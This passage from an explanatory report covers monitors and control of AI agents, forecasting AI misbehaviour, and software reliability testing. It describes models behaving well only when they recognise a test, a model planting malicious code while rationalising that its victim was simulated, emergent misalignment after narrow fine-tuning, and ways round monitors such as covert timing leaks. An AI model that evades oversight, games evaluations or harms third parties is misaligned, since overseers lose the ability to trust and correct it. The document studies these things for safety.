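This limit is serious only under Panigrahy and Sharan's strict definition of general intelligence, and they note that people may use looser definitions in practice. A system that replied "don't know" about contrived programs of this sort, and answered everything else correctly, would still be extremely useful.

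### Monitors that watch what happens

A monitor watches a program's actions as it runs and can stop it, whereas a guard evaluates the program beforehand. An action might be a command to a device, a call to the operating system or a symbol written to a file. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden.

If the policy is a list of harmful actions, a monitor can easily enforce it by checking whether each action is on the list before the program takes it. For example, it can let the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture run indefinitely and stop it only if it tries to delete a message. This requires no number theory, because the monitor only has to check whether the next command is a deletion. No monitor can determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete anything.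 But checking each command is enough to prevent every deletion, and it never stops a program that wasn't about to delete something.

This works only if someone has listed the harmful actions and the monitor can see and stop every action. The harm must also lie in the action itself. Suppose the agent emails the accounts department a script that would erase the accounts, and somebody there will run it. Sending an email is an ordinary action, and this one is harmful only because of its text.

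Amer and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that the monitor then loses its advantage. Let *B* be the set of texts that the agent must not deliver. An exact monitor would have to decide before each delivery whether the text belongs to *B*, and it can't do so in every case if *B* is undecidable. The company could put a second monitor on the accounts department's computer, where erasing the accounts is again an action that a monitor can block.

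There is no equivalent remedy if the email persuades a person to do something harmful, since no monitor can stop a person's next action. Amer and colleagues extend their theorem to a recipient who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory, but they warn that this is "not a theorem about persuasion", because real people differ from this recipient in these ways. So nobody has proved that a filter for manipulative emails must fail. A company that wanted an exact filter would first have to define "manipulative" precisely enough for a program to apply.

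### What stopping a program can achieve

A monitor can also take past events into account. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It changes state when the program first reads a file, and from then on it stops any attempt to send. A company could use such a monitor to stop an agent from emailing anyone after it has opened the payroll folder.

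Schneider proved that a monitor whose only power is to stop a program can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens. Any violation occurs at a definite step of a single run, and nothing afterwards can undo it. One example is "never delete a message before backing it up". The rule "every customer eventually gets an answer" isn't a safety property, because the answer could still come however long a customer has waited. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the goods, but it can't make the seller deliver them.

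Information leaks are harder to deal with. Suppose an agent that knows a confidential bid replies to a rival's email at 9:01 if the bid is high and at 9:02 if it is low. Neither reply is suspicious in itself. Detecting the leak requires comparing what the agent did with what it would have done if the bid had been different, but a monitor observes only what it did. Schneider notes that the company can still enforce a stricter rule, such as no contact with rivals, although this also forbids harmless messages.

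Some monitors can also insert or suppress actions, and Amer and colleagues note that these can enforce more rules. But monitors that only stop a program can be safely combined. Two of them running together enforce both their rules, because stopping a program early never makes it break the kind of rule they enforce. The program in the earlier example that restored deleted invoices filled the bin because it added actions of its own. Perrow's warning about interacting safeguards therefore applies less to safeguards that only forbid actions. These can still cause other harm, for instance by stopping an agent halfway through paying the staff.

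*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes similar work by Ray on gates that check each of an AI agent's tool calls before it runs. In practice, the difficulty is mostly in meeting the assumptions. Schneider assumes that the program cannot tamper with the monitor and that the monitor sees every relevant step. He warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The unknown vulnerability in the Hugging Face break-in was a similar hidden route.

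### Finite outputs and average errors

Real language models stop at some maximum length, so they are not full generators and the first theorem does not apply to them. They have only finitely many possible outputs, so an exact guard exists in principle as a table with the right verdict for each output. But no algorithm can produce the correct table for every maximum length, because it would then decide the whole policy. There are also far too many possible outputs to write the table out one entry at a time. Amer and colleagues add that a particular system might still have an exact guard that takes little compute to run.

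Undecidability by itself also does not force a guard's average error in ordinary use above any particular level. Although infinitely many strings are possible, some finite set of them accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of what the model actually produces. A guard that passes the permitted members of this set and blocks everything else will never let a forbidden output through, and will block a permitted one less than once in every 1,000 outputs. The same argument works for any percentage below 100. Someone must still find out which members of the set are permitted, and no single algorithm can do that for every such set.

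A low average is little comfort if somebody is choosing the inputs. Suppose that one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, who gets a forbidden output past the guard half the time, and that each such output costs the company £20,000. The expected loss is then at least

0.001 × 0.5 × £20,000 = £10 per request,

however rarely the guard errs on ordinary requests. At 10,000 requests a month, the company should expect to lose £100,000 a month. This calculation applies equally to decidable policies, so the risk comes from the attacker's skill and not from Turing's theorem.

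### Building only systems that halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They conclude that engineers should use components with proven properties to build systems that must halt, and stop trying to check arbitrary ones.

An ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations. If its input is *L* bits long, someone could in principle test all 2^*L* inputs, so its alignment is decidable. In practice, this is infeasible even for short inputs. A 37-character message takes about 300 bits, and 2^300 is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

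Their more practical suggestion is to run a "judge" program on each output and replace anything it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that the combined system satisfies the judge. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people want. A judge that examines each output separately may also miss harm from a series of individually acceptable steps.

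Agents undo the guarantee of halting, because they call a model repeatedly. Each call ends, but a loop that continues "until the job is finished" may not. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that ends the whole run after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest giving the system a utility function of the form

*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*),

where *R* is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C* is a cost that grows with time *t* until it exceeds any possible reward. An agent with this function would eventually prefer to stop, unlike the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which keeps fetching water until the house floods. The counter seems much the better of the two. It works whatever the agent is trying to do, while the utility function works only if training has really produced an agent with those preferences.

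A system that always halts is not necessarily safe. An agent managing a mailbox could delete every message in ten seconds and then halt. Melo and colleagues agree that their proposal only makes it possible to check alignment, and does not make a system aligned or the check practical.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that limiting the question to finite systems helps little. Checking even one finite system can take more computing than is feasible, as with chess, which has about 10^44 positions. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite systems. If a system can rewrite itself, Rice's theorem also implies that no algorithm can always tell whether a property that holds now will survive the next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that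 only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified to remain safe.

The point about cost is a good one. Trakhtenbrot's theorem matters less to a company that needs a guarantee for only one computer, unless its system might turn itself into any possible computer. But the conclusion about self-modification goes further than the proof. Suppose a mailbox agent rewrites its own filing rules every night, while a monitor that it can't alter blocks all deletions. The agent's behaviour keeps changing, yet we know it will delete nothing as long as the assumptions behind the monitor hold. We can establish this property for this system even though no method can do so for every property of every self-modifying system.

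The same example also counters Gumbau Mezquita's argument that any supervisor capable of auditing a general AI would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor. That may be true of a supervisor that has to judge everything the AI does, but a program that blocks deletions needs only a few lines of code, and engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

### General guarantees and particular ones

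Yampolskiy defends focusing on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he argues that anyone who could control that could control anything simpler. This is a reasonable research strategy, but failing to control every possible superintelligence would not show that nobody can control a particular, weaker system. The impossibility view only gives us good reason to disbelieve anyone who promises a perfect guardrail for policies about meaning or effects in general.

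People who rely on forecasts never needed an absolute guarantee. Amer and colleagues recommend replacing the requirement that a system "never output X", where X depends on meaning, with a tolerated error rate under stated conditions of use and against a stated attacker. Computability theory leaves open whether anyone can measure that rate accurately and whether it will be low enough.

These results most strengthen the case for containment, as long as the limits apply to actions. A bank can enforce a daily spending limit without judging whether the agent is honest. It can't refuse payments "made with intent to defraud" in the same way, because paying a false invoice and paying a genuine one are the same action.

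Undecidability doesn't prevent an investigator from tracing a failure after it has happened. The investigator needs to know only what the agent did in one finished run, not what it would do on every possible input. With the agent's code, inputs and random numbers, the investigator could replay that run and find the step at which the agent deleted the invoice.

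## How well AI behaviour can be forecast in practice

Computability theory allows estimates of how often an AI system will misbehave, but the only way to learn whether they are accurate is to check them against what the system does. Researchers have checked estimates of quantities ranging from a model's average error to the chance that it will attack a third party's software, and the accuracy has varied widely.

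### From training loss to abilities

The oldest successful forecasts concern a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI trained many language models of different sizes and found that the loss *L* falls as a power of the amount of computing *C* used in training, roughly

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05).

Training a model with ten times as much computing multiplies its loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A developer can plot the losses of a few models trained with little computing on logarithmic scales, then extend the line to predict the loss of a model trained with far more. OpenAI used a similar method to forecast GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

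Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it reveals little about any particular ability. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the last digit of a sum. A model that guesses among the ten digits has a loss of about 2.3 on that token, and a model that can add has a loss near 0. Learning to add therefore lowers the average by only 0.000023, which is too little to notice in a total of around 2. The ability to break into a server might be just as hard to detect from the loss.

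In 2022 researchers at Google and elsewhere described many "emergent" abilities, which larger models had but smaller ones lacked, and which could not be predicted from the smaller models' scores. A group at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored, which can make steady improvement look sudden. For example, if a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right 80 per cent of the time will get the whole answer right 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per token, that rises to 60 per cent.

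This explains many jumps, but someone who needs a working program still sees a jump from useless to useful. It helps forecasters only if they thought to measure the relevant ability in small models. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether anyone can predict an ability without knowing what to look for, and *Automation Without Understanding* was still pessimistic about that in 2026.

Once a model exists and some of its abilities have been measured, the others are much easier to predict. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new model's benchmark scores from a few known ones, using the scores of older models. For eight models released in early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.5, the median error was 6 to 12 points with one known score and 0.5 to 4 points with ten. Such predictions can save a lot of testing, but benchmark scores mostly measure a model's abilities, and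 safety also depends on how it will behave.

### Rates of misbehaviour in ordinary use

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The forecast was the share of bad replies. The researchers later graded real conversations with the new model in the same way, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in all.

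The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Copying the previous model's rates could also have produced a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model. Williams and colleagues therefore compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model. The simulation was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories, and it was no better on average. It was more useful where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was closer in 8 of 11 such categories.

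The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

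Such differences are harder to remove for agents, whose next step depends on files, websites and other people's systems. Running an unreleased agent on the real systems would be too dangerous, so the researchers used another model to simulate tool responses for OpenAI's internal coding agents, giving it the relevant code and records of past responses. When a third model was asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, it was wrong 49.5 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. Replaying GPT-5.4's own work in this way also gave misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones, although forecasting a new model's behaviour is harder.

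These forecasts assume that people will use the new model as they used the last one. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in service than it did between one model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions during that time. An advantage of the method is that outsiders can use it. With public conversations from 2023 and 2024 in place of OpenAI's private ones, the average error rose only from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

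### Behaviours too rare to show up in tests

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast such failures from a small test in which none of them occurs. It works as follows:

1. Collect some queries, say 1,000, of the kind the model will receive in use.
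2. For each query, estimate the probability *p* that the model's reply will show the bad behaviour. A query that nearly always gets a refusal may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts.
3. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*, where 1/*n* is the share of queries that score at least *ψ*.
5. Extend the line to the share of interest, such as one query in 100,000.

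The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume they follow the Gumbel distribution, which produces a straight line.

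Suppose the worst of the 1,000 queries has a probability of 10^(−3) of producing the behaviour, and the tenth worst has a probability of 10^(−5). Going from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000 then shrinks the size of the exponent from 5 to 3, a factor of 0.6. On a straight line, every further factor of ten in the number of queries shrinks it by the same factor, so it should be 1.8 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.08 for the worst in 100,000. Since 10^(−1.08) is about 0.08, a deployment of 100,000 queries should include one that produces the behaviour about once in 12 attempts, although no query in the test did so more than once in 1,000.

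Small probabilities also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence, and the simpler method put the risk too low 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the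 Gumbel method.

The method did better on questions that asked a model to choose between two actions, one of which would gain it power or prevent people from shutting it down. The researchers varied the instructions that set up the model for a job, such as medical assistant, and forecast the highest probability of the bad choice. Their forecasts were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 in the case a developer would care about, where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not. The models also only chose between written options, which is very different from taking actions.

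All this assumes that real queries come from the same source as the test queries. An attacker who changes approach after every refusal breaks that assumption. It also assumes that the ten worst test queries show the shape of the tail, which they may not if the test left out the most dangerous kinds of request. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones spans six.

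### Narrow training with broad effects

The extreme-value method also requires someone to name the behaviour in advance. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found one that nobody seems to have predicted. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called "emergent misalignment". Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the discovery was accidental.

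Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and called it surprising. They produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. One model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. They also found a pattern of activity inside the models, which they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. The pattern sometimes appeared before the models' answers showed anything wrong, so it might serve as an early warning. Training on about 200 examples of good code was enough to undo the damage from training on insecure code.

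Li and colleagues offer a way to forecast which prompts will draw malicious answers from a model after harmful training. They reject the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. Before the training, they recorded the numbers that the model computes internally while reading each training prompt, and averaged them. They then measured how far the numbers for 822 other prompts lay from that average. After the training, the closest prompts drew the most malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance rose. Changing only the format of the training examples, for instance by rewriting medical advice as computer code, roughly halved the effect on average. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used similar internal measurements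 to account for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores between questions.

These are real forecasts, because the measurements come before the training. But they predict which questions will bring out the worst answers only once somebody already knows there will be bad answers. The correlation of −0.73 is for groups of up to 20 prompts at the best-performing layer of each network, and it would probably be weaker for single prompts.

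Predicting whether the effect will appear at all is harder. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large, and stopping training early usually prevented it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. Researchers now understand a good deal about this unexpected effect, but that is weak evidence that they could predict another.

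### Agents that succeed only some of the time

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and a small difference in an early step can change everything after it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The benchmarks were GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. They scored each agent on twelve metrics of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

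To measure consistency, they ran every task five times. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². Suppose two mailbox agents each attempt five tasks five times and succeed in 20 of the 25 attempts. Agent A always completes four of the tasks and always fails the other one, so it scores 1 on every task. Agent B completes every task four times out of five, so it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 on each. Both are 80 per cent accurate, but the company can avoid Agent A's failures by no longer giving it the task it can't do.

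Calibration measures whether an agent's confidence matches its success. Suppose an agent reports 90 per cent confidence on 60 tasks and completes 42 of them, which is 70 per cent. It reports 60 per cent confidence on another 40 tasks and completes 24, which is exactly 60 per cent. The average gap, weighted by the number of tasks, is

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12,

and the calibration score is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. An agent that reported 66 per cent confidence on all 100 tasks and completed 66 would score a perfect 1, but nobody could tell from its confidence which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often an agent is more confident about a success than about a failure.

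Accuracy rose greatly over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules. Consistency stayed low, even though the researchers had turned off randomness in the models' word choice where they could, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when someone rephrased the instructions. Discrimination on GAIA did not noticeably improve, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

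Part of this lag arises because the consistency score can fall when an agent improves. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now completes it three times in five drops from 1 to 0.04. The evidence is also fairly limited. The researchers tested one agent program per benchmark and used only 26 tasks on τ-bench, after removing 24 with known errors. Still, low consistency makes it hard to predict how the next run will go.

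### What a model says and what it does

The easiest way to forecast what a model will do is to ask it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted at the UK's AI Security Institute, examined how well this works. The study followed a hacking test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and described the project's maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise.

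The investigators replayed the incident in a simulation. They edited the summary of its own work that Mythos 5 had been relying on just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the attack. When asked, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the task once about four pieces had been added. When allowed to continue, it attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

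A forecast based on the model's answers would have been badly wrong, while a forecast that it would obey a plain prohibition would have been right 22 times out of 25. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they had said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. The result depends somewhat on the question, since just three models showed a clear gap between answer and conduct when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real. All of the tests were hacking exercises, where the model's job was to attack something, and the gap may be smaller in other kinds of work.

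Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning" because Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, but many human programmers also keep such files. They found no clearly bad arguments for thinking the maintainer was real. If a model's reasoning favours whatever conclusion lets it finish the task, its statements will be least reliable as forecasts when the task and the rules conflict.

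### When the model recognises the test

Forecasters can put a model in a situation and watch what it does, rather than rely on what it says. The institute built 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. It also examined the models' written reasoning to see why they sometimes held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
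|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 attacked at the same rate, but forecasts for them should differ. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

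The low rates of Anthropic's newer models are also hard to interpret, because those models suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. Imagine a model that recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations that it takes to be real. Its rate in testing will be

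0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 per cent = 1 per cent.

Suppose a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it does not suspect a test, as in real use, and never when it recognises one. If the next version recognises 99 per cent of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour will fall to 0.1 per cent, while the rate in real use will still be 10 per cent.

Tests can also overestimate how often a model would attack real systems. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it had concluded that nobody could get hurt, in which case its 32 per cent attack rate is too high as a forecast for real systems. But a model can reach the same conclusion wrongly, as Mythos 5 did about the maintainer, so the institute still recommends treating such attacks as important evidence.

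Different tests can give very different rates of harmful behaviour for the same model. Anthropic ran a simulation of another incident, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library. In that test Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully about 30 per cent of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. In the institute's exercises the same two models had rates of 1 and 0.3 per cent. The scenarios and the actions counted differed, but a forecaster who used the results of one test to predict those of the other could easily have been wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

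Strong evidence now supports Arvan's claim that models can recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it identified at least 98.9 per cent of those from conventional tests as tests, and mistook only 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests. Developers can check for such recognition by comparing how often a model mentions being tested in evaluations and in real use, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. But the report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

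Replaying real conversations avoids much of this problem. On all three of Williams and colleagues' measures, signs of test awareness in their simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of the level in real use. However, replays cover only situations that have already occurred. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests did not lead it to expect misbehaviour as serious as that of Mythos 5. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within the rules and gave mixed signals about whether the exercise was real. A test designed for such a situation might look artificial to the model, and a replay of ordinary traffic would probably not include one.

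### Which predictions people can now make

Developers can forecast a model's loss before they train it. They can also forecast how often a chatbot will misbehave in familiar ways, usually to within a factor of five, as long as people use it much as they used the previous chatbot. For rare misbehaviour, they can estimate the rate to an order of magnitude, but only for queries like those they tested, and the estimates are occasionally far off.

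An agent's exact behaviour cannot be predicted even on a task it has just attempted. Agents' goals have been easier to predict. In the incidents it reviewed, Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued any goal beyond their exercises, although in some cases the models tried to stop. Anyone who knew the exercise could have predicted the goal, but not that one model would look for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number to register an email address, or that another would stop its attack when it identified its surroundings as real. None of these studies provides a guaranteed upper limit on how often an agent will do serious harm.

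Before releasing a new agent, a developer could publish how often it expects the agent to take certain harmful actions in real use, and outsiders could then measure how often it does. If the forecasts were within a factor of three over several releases, including one that let the agent do something new, such as spend money, and were clearly more accurate than assuming the rates would not change, this would show that agents' behaviour can be forecast. If the real rates were repeatedly far higher than forecast as models became better at recognising tests, even the forecasts for chatbots would be in doubt.

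## How much reliability testing can establish in advance

A forecast that is right on average can still greatly underestimate how often a particular agent causes harm. A company that lets an agent make payments wants evidence that the rate of serious failures is below a stated limit. Engineers looked for this kind of evidence about ordinary software decades before large language models existed, and found that testing alone can provide it only when the limit is fairly high.

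### Three divided by t

Suppose a program fails at random, at a constant average rate of *λ* times an hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*λt*). If engineers run it for *t* hours and see no failure, they can rule out any rate that would have produced such a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate left satisfies

e^(−*λt*) = 0.05, so *λ* = (ln 20)/*t* ≈ 3/*t*.

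After 3,000 clean hours, for example, the 95 per cent upper limit is one failure per 1,000 hours.

Airliners have to meet a much stricter limit. Regulators want failures that would prevent a safe landing to be so rare that none is expected in the whole life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights, which works out at about one failure per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is some 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand machines running day and night.

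The same formula works for an AI agent if we count tasks instead of hours:

| Limit to be shown | Clean tasks needed | Harmful acts in a billion tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

A developer could test an agent on 3 million tasks, but an agent that only just meets the limit of one harmful act per million tasks will still commit about a thousand in a billion tasks. That may be acceptable for misfiled invoices but not for leaked medical records.

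If one harmful act occurs during the test, the developer can continue testing the same model, but the number of tasks needed rises from 3 million to about 4.7 million. If the developer instead retrains the model to remove the fault, the count starts again.

The tasks must also be a fair sample of real use. Suppose all 3 million tasks come from 300 customers, and whether the agent misbehaves depends on how a customer has set up its computers. The effective sample size is then 300, and the test shows only that fewer than about 1 per cent of customers have a dangerous set-up. The grader must also recognise harm when it occurs. If it misses half of all harmful acts at random, the developer needs twice as many tasks, but if it always misses one kind of harm, adding tasks will not help to find it.

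### An even chance of lasting as long again

In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how likely a program is to keep working, given that it has worked so far. They started from ignorance, treating every failure rate as equally plausible. Each clean hour makes high rates less plausible. Averaging over the rates that remain, the chance that a program with *t* clean hours behind it will run for another *s* is

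*t*/(*t* + *s*).

When *s* equals *t*, this is one half, so a program that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of running for another year without failing. Similarly, an agent that has completed a million tasks without failing has an even chance of completing the next million without failing, and about one chance in 1,000 of doing so for the next billion.

These figures depend on the assumption used to represent ignorance of the failure rate. Another common assumption gives a 71 per cent chance of no failures in the next million tasks and about a 3 per cent chance of none in the next billion. Under either assumption, a short test does not justify a guarantee covering a much longer period of use.

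The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways round the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One was to repair a program each time it fails and extrapolate the improvement. In one program they analysed, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous level. At that pace, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough for flight control. But bugs take longer to appear as the program improves, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years (by coincidence, the same figure as before).

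They also considered testing faster than real time. A system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. This wouldn't speed up testing for flight control, which handles about ten inputs a second. It is more promising for AI agents, since a developer can simulate thousands of tasks at once. But simulations are less realistic, and differences between simulated and real tools caused the worst errors in OpenAI's forecasts.

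### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Another way out is to write the program three times and let the versions vote. If each fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together in about

3 × (10^(−6))² = 3 × 10^(−12)

of runs, or three in a trillion. Engineers could test each version for a feasible time and let multiplication do the rest.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for an anti-missile program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and did not allow them to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that testing would not remove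 the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, when about 127 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two cases, eight programs failed. Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. For example, one can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student remembered only one of these values.

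The result angered Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the method at UCLA, and several of his former students. They objected that Knight and Leveson had imposed no proper development method, and that 200 tests were too few. In their own study, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before accepting the programs. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the students who wrote the programs had tested them before the 200 tests, and that the programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA studies that had published failure rates. They also argued that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because two different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics did test this,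 with 20 programs from four universities, and also found that they were not.

Knight and Leveson were right that separately written programs do not fail independently, but their data also show that voting helps. On average, a single program failed 700 times in a million cases and a group of three failed 40 times. If failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed about once, so the benefit of voting cannot be calculated by multiplying the programs' failure rates.

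Testing also cannot establish that software versions fail independently at the reliability levels airliners need. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they really fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that their system was hundreds of times safer than it is.

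### Ariane 5

Identical copies of a system share every design mistake. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its two units for measuring its movements, one active and one on standby, had the same hardware and software. Both shut down, the standby unit first, because a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed was too large for the format the software was converting it into.

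The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) found no physical fault in either of the rocket's two inertial reference units. The specification required a unit to shut down after any software exception, because its designers assumed that errors come from random hardware faults, which a second unit can cover. The software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well, and the calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed the values would stay within limits and wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent.

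More flights of Ariane 4 would not have revealed the problem, because Ariane 5 flew a different path. A single ground test with simulated data from the new path would have revealed it, but nobody ran one. The European Space Agency promised in *Ariane 501* (1996) to test the units on realistic trajectories and to stop the units from shutting down when they detected a fault.

### What regulators did instead

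Butler and Finelli wrote that engineers were in a "terrible bind" because they had to either accept a much looser reliability requirement or give up on demonstrating the strict one by experiment. Aviation regulators kept the strict requirement and asked for other evidence.

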